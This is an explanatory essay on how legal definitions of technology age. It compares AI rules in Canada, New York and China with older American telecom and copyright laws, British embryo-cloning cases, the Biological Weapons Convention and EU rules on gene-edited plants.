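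In November 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent the House of Commons industry committee a set of amendments. They listed seven classes of high-impact use, including employment decisions, and let the cabinet change the list. They also defined a general-purpose system as one designed for, or adaptable to, many fields and purposes, including some its developers had not considered. Before releasing such a system, a developer would have had to assess its likely harms, take measures against them and test whether the measures worked. The public would also have had to be able to recognise any text, images or audio it generated as machine-made.

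These amendments would have repaired the bill much as the EU repaired its own, by adding duties for developers to a list of regulated uses. But the committee had not finished when the government ended the parliamentary session on 6 January 2025, after Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation. The bill died, so no company ever had to comply with it and its duties were never tested in practice.

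Leaving the key term undefined could have helped, because the cabinet could have written criteria that included chatbots without asking Parliament again. But the cabinet would have gained that power only once the bill passed, and the missing detail gave opponents a good reason to delay the bill.

### New York lets employers decide whether they are covered

Local Law 144 covers "automated employment decision tools". Under the definition quoted in Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* (2023), such a tool must derive from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, and must issue a "simplified output" such as a score or recommendation. The employer must use that output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Employers with such a tool must have it independently audited for sex and race bias every year, publish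 a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

A chatbot that ranks job applicants seems to fit the technical part of this definition. Whether the employer has any duties depends on the last part, which the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) interpreted in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). An employer is covered if it relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, a firm with 300 applicants is covered if it considers only the 20 that the chatbot picks, but not if a recruiter also scores every CV and the firm gives both scores equal weight.

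Each employer judges for itself whether it gives a tool's output enough weight for the law to apply, and outsiders cannot check that judgement. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in late 2023. They found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. The other employers may have broken the law, but they may also have used no such tool, or given its output too little weight to be covered. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning the public cannot tell compliance from violation.

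Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. A single continuing violation carries a maximum fine of $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while an unfavourable audit could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs the employer much more.

A longer search had similar results. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 44 reports containing 116 audits published by early November 2024. About 2 percent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, had audits that the search could find. According to an industry report, more than 98 percent of those companies used software to track applicants, though the law would not cover all such software.

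The audits revealed little. Their main statistic is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators informally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. Nearly all the ratios Wright and colleagues saw were above 0.8, perhaps because employers with worse results kept them private. In the larger sample, 53 percent of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8.

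Missing data made even the good results doubtful. In 83 percent of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. In the example, 50 more people might have applied without giving their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150 and their ratio about 0.53. If it advanced them all, the ratio would be 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for the published audits and found that 70 percent of the ratios could fall below 0.8 in the worst case. That case is extreme, and the share fell to 28 percent when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones.

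An employer may also rely on an audit that pools results from other employers using the same tool. Pooling would probably work even less well for a chatbot, because each employer writes its own instructions, so two firms could get quite different rankings from the same model.

The city did little to enforce the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, three quarters never reached DCWP. The agency agreed to most of the audit's recommendations, including better handling of complaints. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) has since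 required a study of how such tools affect employees.

ChatGPT caused few of these problems. The law would have missed most employers even if hiring software had stayed as it was in 2021, because coverage depended on how much weight an employer privately gave to a score.

### How much was drafting, and how much was the regulator?

China's definition was broad enough that its regulators didn't have to argue about whether it covered chatbots. The unsuitable duties were a drafting failure, but the regulators corrected it within eight months of ChatGPT's release because they could issue another rule themselves. If the same text had been a statute, providers might have had to label chatbot answers for years.

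This speed is due more to the kind of body that made the rule than to the country. Zou and Zhang point out that laws passed by China's legislature can take several years. The government put a general AI law on its legislative plan in June 2023, but the law had not appeared by the time their article came out in January 2025.

The term Canada left undefined would have mattered much less under a regulator like China's, which could have defined it by the summer of 2023. In Canada, defining it required a vote in Parliament and then about two years of work. A drafter who leaves a term undefined therefore relies on another body to define it quickly, and should have a reason to expect that it will.

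New York had such a body in DCWP, which was still writing its detailed rules when ChatGPT appeared and adopted them more than four months later. If the statute allowed it, DCWP could have asked employers to report which tools they used, or at least to explain why they considered themselves exempt. Instead it let employers decide whether they were exempt and checked very few of them. That left it with little information about how the rules were working, which limited the usefulness of its power to update them.

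A regulator that can issue a second rule within months needs less foresight than a legislature, but it can make mistakes faster, as the April 2023 draft showed. Zou and Zhang warn that issuing one interim rule after another can leave companies with a patchwork of overlapping requirements. These three cases differ in too many ways to measure how much drafting and institutions each affected how well the rules aged.

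### What later drafters did

People who wrote rules after 2022 knew about general-purpose models, yet most did not define them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers laws, guidance, strategies and bills up to 30 July 2026. The twenty jurisdictions include the EU, Japan, Brazil and Kenya but not the United States or China, where companies develop the most advanced models. Of the 101 instruments that addressed general-purpose AI, 42 defined it or something close to it, and 59 (58 percent) did not.

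The 58 percent figure is less damning than it sounds because the survey includes rules against particular harms, such as voice cloning, if they expressly apply to AI-generated material. A ban on cloning someone's voice without consent can work well without defining a general-purpose model. A duty to test such models before release does need a definition, because a developer has to know whether its model is covered. More worryingly, 15 of the 20 binding instruments contain no definition, while nearly half of the non-binding ones do.

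The survey found 52 definitions, since some instruments have several. Just over two thirds do not mention the ability to perform many tasks, although this ability made general-purpose models hard to fit into rules based on use. Eighteen define generative AI only by what it produces, an approach close to China's in 2022. These include Canada's single definition, which is in a non-binding text.

Half of the definitions describe a model, and only four clearly describe a system built on one. Many of the others mix the two or refer vaguely to "technology", so it can be unclear whether a duty applies to the company that trained the model or the one that built a product with it.

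In 15 of the 17 jurisdictions with a definition, the rules cover a model if it matches a written description or produces a specified type of content. Only the EU and South Korea also use capability triggers, a category in which Schwab and colleagues include training-compute thresholds, and let an authority designate individual models.

Most binding duties apply to organisations that governments already regulated for other reasons. For instance, an Australian standard covers suppliers of internet services, and a Brazilian resolution covers courts that use AI. Legislators in Kenya, Chile, Brazil and Nigeria have drafted bills that would make risk assessments mandatory for AI providers, but none had passed by the end of July 2026.

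## What happened to older rules that named a particular technology?

AI rules are too young to show how their wording ages over decades, but three American laws passed between 1986 and 1992 are old enough. Congress wrote them with the equipment of the time in mind: digital tape recorders, mail servers with little storage, and machines that dialled random telephone numbers. Courts and regulators have since had to apply them to MP3 players, permanent email archives and cloned voices. Other countries have had similar trouble. Britain, for example, passed a cloning ban that named the wrong technique.

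### The Rio and the Audio Home Recording Act

Record companies feared digital tape because people could make copies of copies with almost no loss of quality, whereas analogue cassettes sounded worse with each successive copy. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 required anyone who made or imported a "digital audio recording device" to pay royalties and include a system that read copyright codes and limited copying from copies.

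In 1998 the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents the major record companies, went to court to stop Diamond Multimedia from selling the Rio. This was a player about the size of a cassette. It held roughly an hour of music as MP3 files, which take up about a twelfth of the usual space. The trial judge thought the Act covered the Rio but refused to stop its sale, according to Internet Library. The RIAA appealed and lost more heavily. In the Ninth Circuit's *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc* (1999), the judges worked through three definitions, each of which depended on the next:

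1. A digital audio recording device is a machine whose recording function is "designed or marketed for the primary purpose of" making digital audio copied recordings for private use.
2. A digital audio copied recording is a digital copy of a digital musical recording, made "directly from another digital musical recording or indirectly from a transmission".
3. A digital musical recording is a physical object that holds "only sounds" and material incidental to them. The definition excludes any object "in which one or more computer programs are fixed".

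The Rio could copy music only from the hard drive of a personal computer. A hard drive is a physical object, but it also holds word processors, calendars and databases, so it failed the "only sounds" test. The exclusion for objects containing programs also ruled it out. A Senate committee's list of the objects it had in mind included compact discs, cassettes and mini-discs, but not hard drives.

The RIAA also relied on the words "indirectly from a transmission", arguing that someone could record a radio broadcast digitally, load the recording onto a computer and copy it to the Rio. The judges answered that "indirectly" meant copying a recording by way of a broadcast, so the device had to record the broadcast itself, which the Rio could not do. On the RIAA's reading, the Act would have restricted second-hand recordings of the radio but not direct ones.

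The trial judge had relied on the Act's purpose and objected that a literal reading would let any manufacturer avoid the Act by passing music through a computer. The appeal judges conceded this might be true, but wrote that the Act "seems to have been expressly designed to create this loophole". Computers were exempt because their primary purpose is not to copy music. According to Diamond, which had a sworn statement from one of the negotiators, the computer industry would have fought the bill without that exemption.

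So Congress had left computers out deliberately, apparently to get the bill passed, when music files were too big for most people to download. An early draft had covered sounds recorded "by any method now known or later developed". Those words would not have covered the Rio either, because the hard drive also contained things other than recorded sounds.

The Act's requirements had also stopped making sense. MP3 files generally carried no copyright codes, so the required system would have had nothing to read on a Rio. The Rio could not copy its files to another device anyway, which made it less useful for piracy than a tape recorder that complied with the law.

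### Email older than 180 days

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 sets out when investigators may obtain messages from a communications company. They need a warrant, which requires showing a judge probable cause, for a message that has been in "electronic storage" for "one hundred and eighty days or less". For older messages, the Act let them use a subpoena, which needs no judge's approval, or a court order that required less proof than a warrant. Either way, they had to notify the customer but could delay the notice.

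The six-month cutoff was sensible in 1986. Storage was expensive, and people usually downloaded their mail, after which the company deleted its copy. A message still on the server after six months looked abandoned, or like an ordinary business record. In 2004 Google launched Gmail with a free gigabyte of storage and told people they need never delete a message again. From then on, a message's age mostly showed that somebody had kept it, so the unchanged cutoff no longer identified the kind of mail Congress had in mind.

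Courts disagreed even about whether a message still counted as being in "electronic storage" once its owner had opened it and left it on the server. The main correction came in a constitutional ruling, *United States v. Warshak* (2010). Investigators had used a subpoena and a court order to get about 27,000 emails belonging to Steven Warshak, who sold herbal supplements. The federal appeals court for four states, including Ohio and Michigan, held that people can reasonably expect their email to be private, and that the Act was therefore unconstitutional to the extent that it let the government read email without a warrant. The court still let prosecutors keep the evidence against Warshak because investigators had relied on the Act in good faith.

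Large email companies then began to demand warrants across the country, and in 2013 the Justice Department told Congress that it saw no principled basis for the 180-day line. In April 2016 the House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 to require a warrant regardless of a message's age. The bill's Senate sponsors withdrew it after colleagues proposed amendments to widen surveillance powers. The House passed the bill again in February 2017, but the Senate did not.

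### One telephone law, two results

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 is the most useful of the three laws for comparing wording, because half of one sentence aged well and the other half aged badly. That sentence restricts the use of "any automatic telephone dialing system or an artificial or prerecorded voice" in calls to mobile phones, emergency lines and hospital rooms. Callers who break the rule can owe up to $1,500 per call.

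The Act defines an autodialer as equipment that can "store or produce" the numbers it will call, "using a random or sequential number generator", and can then dial them. Facebook had sent automatic security alerts by text message to Noah Duguid, who had no Facebook account. Facebook's equipment took numbers from a database and did not generate them. Duguid argued that the phrase about a number generator applied only to "produce", so equipment that stored numbers and dialled them was also an autodialer.

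In *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Facebook. It held that a phrase at the end of a list normally applies to the whole list, and noted that Duguid's reading would have classified virtually every modern mobile phone as an autodialer. Duguid warned that number generators were a "senescent technology", but the court replied that it could not rewrite the Act "to update it for modern technology".

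The ruling left the ban on autodialers with little practical effect. As Shanor explains in *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban*, most telemarketers had moved to predictive dialers, which call chosen people from lists. Whether the definition failed depends on which of Congress's aims it is judged against. It still covers machines that dial emergency lines by accident or tie up all of a company's consecutive numbers, which were specific worries in 1991, but it misses much of the intrusive telemarketing that had angered the public.

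By contrast, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the Act, applied the Act's words about voices to AI. In late 2023 it asked for views on AI in telephone calls, and JD Supra reports that 26 state attorneys general urged it to give them clear authority against AI-generated robocalls. In February 2024 the FCC issued a declaratory ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), that "artificial or prerecorded voice" includes current AI systems that generate human voices.

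Telemarketers need a person's written consent before calling with an AI-generated voice, unless an exemption applies. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024) adds that this holds even if a live agent controls the voice during the call. *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) points out that AI robocalls remain legal under the same restrictions as older recorded calls, although some headlines announced that they were now illegal.

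Congress did not need to foresee voice cloning in 1991 for the term "artificial voice" to cover it, because the term describes what the person answering the phone hears, which had not changed. But a "random or sequential number generator" is a part inside the caller's equipment, and telemarketers could replace it without changing anything for the people they called.

### What McLaughlin changed

The FCC's reading became less secure in June 2025 because of another dispute about old equipment. The 1991 Act also restricts advertisements sent to a "telephone facsimile machine". According to the law firm Troutman, a chiropractic practice called McLaughlin sued the drug distributor McKesson over unsolicited faxes, on behalf of recipients who used either ordinary fax machines or online fax services. While the case was pending, the FCC decided that the Act's phrase excluded online services, and the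 trial court considered itself bound by that decision.

The Supreme Court held 6–3 that trial courts are not bound by the agency's interpretation of the Act. They must now find the "best reading" themselves and give the agency's view only "appropriate respect" (Washington Legal Foundation, 2025). Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Why Does the TCPA Equal Chaos* (2025) lists the AI-voice ruling among those defendants may now challenge.

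The FCC had long treated text messages as calls under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Soon after *McLaughlin*, two trial courts disagreed, in decisions issued on the same day, on whether texts count as calls (Troutman, 2025). One judge read the Act's terms as people understood them in 1991, "prior to the invention of text messages", and dismissed the claim (*TCPA Tracker*, 2026). In July 2026 a federal appeal court agreed that texts are not "telephone calls" when people sue over breaches of the national do-not-call list (Manatt, *Seventh Circuit Holds Text Messages Are Not "Telephone Calls"*).

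The TCPA's coverage of AI voices should be more secure. Machine-generated speech fits the ordinary meaning of "artificial voice", in 1991 as much as now, so a court hardly needs the FCC to reach that result. TCPAWorld's *AI Calls After McLaughlin* (2025) also maintains that callers still need consent. A human agent who talks through software that changes or imitates a voice is a harder case, because the FCC's reading goes further beyond the plain words, and a judge might well reject it. The uncertainty also affects callers. NCLC's *Supreme Court TCPA Ruling Restricts FCC's Power* notes that they can no longer count on FCC rulings that favoured them.

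### Dickinson's case for general law

These histories seem to support the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson's argument in *Law Proofing the Future* that legislatures should mostly let existing law govern new technology.

First, lawmakers cannot know enough. Dickinson borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that useful knowledge is scattered among millions of people, who often cannot put it into words or do not have it until they face a decision. After at least a century of interest, experts still disagree about whether moderate drinking is bad for people. Lawmakers can hardly expect to calculate whether a law against deceptive political deepfakes prevents more harm than it causes by discouraging parody.

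Rules written for one technology are difficult to repeal, and agencies that want to revise them must complete several required analyses and risk being sued. Large companies also help write the rules, often in a form that they can comply with more easily than their smaller competitors can.

The third premise is that general law already covers most of the harm. A Georgia court once held a telephone company liable for libel after the company printed a car repair shop's slogan in its directory as "Get it in rear" instead of "Get it in gear". Dickinson reasons that if a company can be liable for a printing error, it can be liable for a defamatory chatbot, provided it designed the system badly or kept publishing a statement after learning it was false. Ordinary fraud and consumer law also covers a shopping website with a fake countdown timer.

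Dickinson concludes that new law should be rare, modest and general, and should usually follow harm. Dickinson and Frazier (2025) make the case for waiting in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, writing that "the best policy emerges from learned experience." The argument depends mostly on its third premise, that general law covers the harm. Without it, the first two premises would show only that specific rules are imperfect, and imperfect rules might still be better than none.

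The older laws support the second premise best. The 180-day line survived a unanimous House vote to remove it, and the autodialer definition had not changed in the thirty years before *Duguid*. The laws only partly support the first premise. Congress did misjudge storage and dialling equipment, but it knowingly exempted computers from the recording law, and an industry's bargaining power explains that better than ignorance does. The phrase "artificial or prerecorded voice" is a counterexample, since it is in a specific statute and has needed no amendment to cover AI.

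The evidence on the third premise is divided. A general constitutional principle did protect email privacy, but only after 24 years. General law handles robocalls poorly because a single unwanted call rarely does enough damage to justify a lawsuit. The 1991 Act makes suing worthwhile by letting recipients claim a fixed sum for each call.

### Dickinson's own example

Dickinson's main case study is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. To punish hackers who broke into sensitive computers, Congress made it a crime to access one without permission or to exceed "authorized access". In 1996 it extended the Act to practically every computer connected to the internet. Once every office worker had a computer, some courts read the Act to cover people who broke an employer's computer policy, which could make checking private email at work a federal crime.

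The Supreme Court rejected this reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had used a work-only database to look up a licence plate for personal reasons. The court held by six votes to three that people exceed their authorized access only when they obtain information that is off limits to them, whatever their motive. Dickinson concludes from this history that a law aimed at a narrow problem can come to cover far more conduct as people change how they use a technology.

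That description is fair, but the Act is an odd example of the dangers of specific wording. "Access" and "authorized" name no technique and would fit an old trespass law. The Act became over-inclusive because its wording was so general, unlike the autodialer definition, which was so narrow that it became under-inclusive.

Dickinson could answer that the Act still singles out computers, and that ordinary property law would have been enough without it. But the dissenting justices in *Van Buren* drew on ordinary property law to defend the broad reading. At common law, someone who uses another person's property beyond what the owner has agreed to can be liable, and the dissenters saw the officer's search the same way. Property law might therefore have produced the result Dickinson criticises.

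### Certainty, and waiting for harm

Dickinson concedes that specific rules tell people in advance what they may do, and gives the example of speed limits, which most drivers prefer to a ban on driving unreasonably fast. Montana tried a reasonableness standard for speeding from 1995 to 1998. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argues that precise rules take more work to write than vague standards but less to apply, because no one has to work out their meaning in each case. A rule therefore has the advantage where people do the same thing millions of times, as telemarketers do. But certainty also helps companies design around a rule. After *Duguid*, a telemarketer could avoid the autodialer ban by not using a number generator.

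A second reply is that general law usually acts only after somebody has suffered harm. Dickinson regards this as an advantage, since courts then know the facts, but the law may not compensate the first victims. Dickinson's history of the elevator cites two such cases. In New York in 1880, a person who had fallen down an elevator shaft lost the case because no evidence showed how the door had come to be open. In 1895, a Wisconsin court dismissed a claim against an elevator manufacturer because the plaintiff had no contract with the manufacturer.

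Courts did not make it easier to sue manufacturers without proving carelessness until around the middle of the twentieth century. Dickinson acknowledges that opaque AI systems make carelessness hard to prove again, for instance when a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that is not there. Courts could respond by presuming carelessness or by holding the manufacturer liable without fault. They could also change nothing and leave injured people to rely on their own insurance. Nobody building or riding in such a car can know which option a court will choose until after an accident.

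## Do technology-neutral definitions last longer?

The 1991 American telephone law still covers cloned voices because Congress described what the person answering the phone hears and named no machine. Technology-neutral definitions deliberately avoid naming a technology. Biotechnology is a hard test for them because biologists have learned to splice, copy, edit and write DNA since the early 1970s. Lawmakers have used very different wording to regulate the results. A 1972 arms treaty bans biological agents according to their purpose, Britain's 1990 law on human embryos mentioned the process that creates them, and the European Union's 2001 rules on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) depend on the method used to alter the organism.

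### A weapons ban that names no technique

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972. Later that year, biochemists at Stanford University reported joining DNA from different organisms, the recombinant DNA technique on which genetic engineering is based. The treaty's definition already covered biological agents made this way. Member states promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes".

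The international lawyer Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov (2021), in an introductory note on the treaty for the United Nations, calls this a "type/quantity/purpose" criterion. For example, a laboratory may keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but a state with tonnes of it would struggle to name a peaceful use. The same criterion applies whether the bacteria came from a dead cow or a DNA synthesiser.

The negotiators could have used a narrower definition. A 1970 World Health Organization report had described biological weapons as agents that work by multiplying inside their target. That description leaves out toxins, which are poisons produced by living things, because they cannot multiply. The treaty names toxins separately, and its phrase about origin also covers toxins that chemists make without any organism.

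Arms-control specialists usually speak of a general-purpose criterion, which bans everything in a category except for permitted purposes. *Science and Technology and their Impacts on the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (Hart and Trapp, 2011) describes it as the mechanism that brings new discoveries and future agents under the treaty. The member states also hold regular review conferences, which must take account of new science. The UN disarmament office's *Science and Technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* says the ban includes artificially created or altered agents.

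The wording therefore still applies after half a century of advances in biology. *The INTENT Framework* (Bijl, Cürük and Ding, 2025) examines newer developments, including gene editing, pathogens designed with AI, and gene drives, which spread an engineered gene through a wild population. All of them involve biological agents, so the treaty applies if somebody makes them for hostile purposes. As of January 2021, the member states had not adopted any amendments.

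### What the treaty could not supply

A definition based on purpose is hard to enforce because a weapons programme and a vaccine programme can use the same bacteria and equipment. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, unlike the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which relies on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A state that suspects another of breaking the convention can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments chosen to hold the convention's official copies, ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years after signing, as President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

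Government experts began studying verification in the early 1990s. Negotiations on a binding protocol followed but collapsed in 2001. In 2022, member states set up another working group, which had published many papers but not reached consensus by the time Bijl and colleagues wrote.

Governments also disagree about what the treaty covers. In 1996 Cuba accused the United States of dropping *Thrips palmi*, an insect that damages crops, from an aircraft. Denmark and the Netherlands answered that the treaty does not cover insects. Bijl and colleagues blame the broad definition, but this dispute was about the word "agents" and would have arisen under many other definitions. In 2022 Russia told the Security Council that the United States was backing a biological weapons programme in Ukraine. Other governments called this disinformation, but the treaty assigned nobody to inspect the laboratories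 and settle the matter.

Bijl and colleagues would keep the definition as it is and grade laboratories on things an auditor can observe. Each laboratory would get a score from 1 (good) to 4 (alarming) for technical risk, management oversight, negligence and transparency, and the average would determine its overall tier. A laboratory in the worst tier could face an international investigation without proof of what its staff intended. This would help with careless laboratories, but averaging seems a poor way to find secret ones, because a laboratory that scored 4 for transparency and 1 for everything else would average only 1.75. The proposal also needs trained auditors, which the treaty does not have, and agreement on what counts as negligence.

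### Cloning and the word "fertilisation"

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it illegal to create or use human embryos outside the body without a licence from a new regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). Parliament also tried to ban cloning in advance. One clause barred licences for "replacing a nucleus of a cell of an embryo" with a nucleus from another cell (the nucleus holds nearly all of a cell's DNA). Another clause defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete".

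In 1996 Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep by a different method, cell nuclear replacement. They took the nucleus out of an unfertilised egg, put in the nucleus of an adult sheep's cell and prompted the egg to develop. The specialist newsletter BioNews explained that this method escaped the ban because the nucleus went into an egg and the clause mentioned only embryos.

The definition caused a bigger problem than the gap in the ban, which only meant that the HFEA could license cloning. If a cloned embryo was not an "embryo" under the Act, because no fertilisation had taken place, nobody needed a licence to make one.

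Bruno Quintavalle, a campaigner for the ProLife Alliance, took this argument to court in 2001. The Alliance opposed embryo research, but it asked judges to declare cloned embryos unregulated because it hoped a win would force the government to ask Parliament for a new law. The High Court agreed with Quintavalle in November 2001, and by early December Parliament had passed an emergency statute, the Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001. The Act made it a crime to place in a woman a human embryo created other than by fertilisation.

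The emergency wording was broader than the 1990 ban because it named no cloning method, so a scientist could not avoid it by inventing a new one. But it dealt only with pregnancy, so on the High Court's reading, researchers could still make cloned embryos in the laboratory without a licence. The Court of Appeal closed that gap on 18 January 2002 by reversing the main part of the judgment, according to the case history in ICLR's *R (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health*.

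### How the judges repaired the definition

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the appeal judges' decision on 13 March 2003 in *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle*. Lord Bingham said a court must give effect to Parliament's purpose and should read a disputed clause in the light of the whole Act and the situation that led to it. He said that if judges read every clause literally, drafters would have to provide for every contingency, and the result might still defeat that purpose.

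In 1990 nobody thought an embryo could exist without fertilisation, so Parliament cannot have chosen the phrase to separate fertilised embryos from some other kind. The judges concluded that the phrase settled when an embryo came under the Act and had nothing to do with how the embryo was made. The clause was meant to protect live human embryos outside the body, including cloned ones.

Lord Bingham did not think this changed the meaning of the words, because old words can keep their meaning and still apply to new things. In an earlier case, a judge had decided that a tape recording was a "document" under court rules because one of a document's main functions is to provide information.

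Emily Jackson, a law lecturer and member of the HFEA, pointed out in BioNews that the judges were not allowed to ask what Parliament would have wanted if it had foreseen cloning, since that would mean making law themselves. Instead they asked what Parliament had *not* been trying to do in 1990, which is a rather fine distinction. The Court of Appeal had admitted to straining the Act's language, while the House of Lords avoided saying so by treating the awkward phrase as not part of the definition.

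The judges also read the definition loosely and the cloning ban strictly, which left cloned embryos regulated but not forbidden. The ProLife Alliance called this politics. BioNews conceded that the two readings looked contradictory, but argued that Parliament had wanted to prevent cloned babies and had never objected to making embryos for research, which the 1990 Act expressly allowed. A more technical defence is that judges are generally reluctant to extend a prohibition beyond its words, because people need to know in advance what is forbidden.

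### The next unclear word

Less than four years later, it was unclear which embryos the word "human" covered. In November 2006, scientists in London and Newcastle asked the HFEA for licences to put human nuclei into animal eggs with their own nuclei removed. The regulator's scientific advisers thought the resulting embryos would count as human because their nuclear DNA would be entirely human, according to the House of Commons Select Committee on Science and Technology's *The HFEA and the current regulatory framework* (2007).

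In *Quintavalle*, Lord Millett had described a human embryo as having "the normal potential to develop" into a human being, and the HFEA treated this as a test the hybrids had to pass to count as human embryos. The committee objected that the only way to test a hybrid was to implant it in a woman, which was illegal. An embryo that failed the test would also have been completely unregulated, which the judges had tried to avoid.

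In January 2007 the HFEA decided that the hybrids were probably within its remit, but it put off deciding on the applications until it had consulted the public. It had been asking for clearer legislation since July 2002. The committee agreed that Parliament should settle the general question, but thought a regulator should meanwhile make judgements within the spirit of the Act. It also thought the HFEA should have started consulting when scientists first mentioned their plans a year earlier.

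Parliament rewrote the definition of an embryo in 2008. The new definition dropped the words "where fertilisation is complete", included eggs undergoing any process that could produce an embryo, and put hybrids in a separate category. Parliament also let ministers add to the definition by regulation when science or medicine changes.

### When is a cabbage a GMO?

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) combines general wording with lists of techniques. It defines a GMO as an organism, other than a human being, whose genetic material has been altered "in a way that does not occur naturally" (quoted in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court*, 2018). An annex exempts two techniques, "mutagenesis" and certain kinds of plant cell fusion, if they do not involve recombinant DNA or similar molecules.

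In 2001 mutagenesis mostly meant exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals. This causes random mutations, and breeders keep the few plants with a useful one. About a decade later scientists developed CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place so that the cell makes a small change while repairing the cut. Making changes this way is also mutagenesis in the ordinary sense, so breeders could argue that the exemption covered it.

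A French farmers' union, Confédération paysanne, and several other groups disagreed and went to court. On 25 July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption did not cover mutagenesis methods that had appeared or mostly developed since the directive's adoption. The Swedish scientist Stefan Jansson, who was growing a gene-edited cabbage, photographed it before and after the ruling. "Yesterday it wasn't a GMO, and now it's a GMO," he told the journal *Nature*, according to EU Law Analysis (2018).

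The court, like the House of Lords, relied on the law's purpose. According to a recital to the directive, it should not apply to techniques with a long safety record, which gene editing did not yet have. Inf'OGM, a French campaign group, traces this idea to the Commission's first proposal in 1988. Six months before the ruling, the court's adviser, the Advocate General, had rejected the link between the recital and the exemption.

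British scientists had greeted *Quintavalle* with relief, but scientists called the European ruling "absurd" and "catastrophic". In both cases judges brought a new technique under an old law. British researchers could then apply to a regulator for a licence to work with cloned embryos. European breeders of edited plants instead faced risk assessments designed mainly for crops containing genes from other species.

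Whether the directive had become too broad depends on its aim. If the aim was to keep a close watch on any technique without a safety record, the ruling served it well. If the aim was to control risky plants, the results were strange, because the directive exempted a plant with many random mutations from radiation but not a plant with one chosen mutation.

The duties were also hard to enforce. Inspectors can usually detect a gene from another species, but when an edit produces the same DNA sequence as a natural mutation, no laboratory test can tell the two apart. The Commission concluded in a 2021 study that the GMO rules were not fit for plants made with some of the newer techniques.

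### The replacement law

EU governments had asked for that study in November 2019. The Commission proposed new rules in July 2023, and Parliament and the Council adopted them on 17 June 2026. According to the European Commission, the rules entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028. Edited plants remain GMOs until then, so correcting the effect of the 2018 ruling will have taken ten years.

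The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) applies to two groups of techniques. Targeted mutagenesis changes DNA at a chosen place, and cisgenesis inserts DNA that breeders could also have obtained by crossing plants. The law treats the resulting plants as conventional ones, apart from some duties such as seed labelling and a ban in organic farming, if an authority confirms that they meet certain conditions. For targeted mutagenesis these are:

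- Each substitution or insertion is at most 20 nucleotides long (a nucleotide is one letter of DNA), while a deletion can be any length.
- Each stretch of DNA that codes for a protein has at most three changes.
- The plant has at most 20 changes for each copy of its genome, which appears to allow 40 in a plant with two copies and 120 in bread wheat, which has six.
- The breeder did not intend the changes to make the plant tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide.

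Edited plants that miss any of these conditions stay under the GMO rules, with some adjustments. The numbers are meant to reflect genetic changes that occur in nature or ordinary breeding. They make the law much more predictable than one that depends on the meaning of "mutagenesis", but they measure how closely a plant resembles conventional ones, and risk only indirectly.

The last condition targets a possible harm, but inconsistently. Parliament and the Council explain in a recital that herbicide-tolerant crops can lead to resistant weeds or heavier spraying "regardless of the breeding technique", yet a conventionally bred crop with the same tolerance is not subject to the GMO rules.

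The new law still depends partly on technique, but it uses broader terms. It does not mention CRISPR, so a better editing tool would qualify if it also changed DNA at chosen places. The Commission can revise the numerical limits by delegated act if scientific evidence shows they no longer match natural or conventional changes. It cannot use that power to bring in animals or microorganisms. The European Commission's *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* confirms that these stay under the 2001 rules, however precisely they are edited.

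### Why neutral wording is not enough

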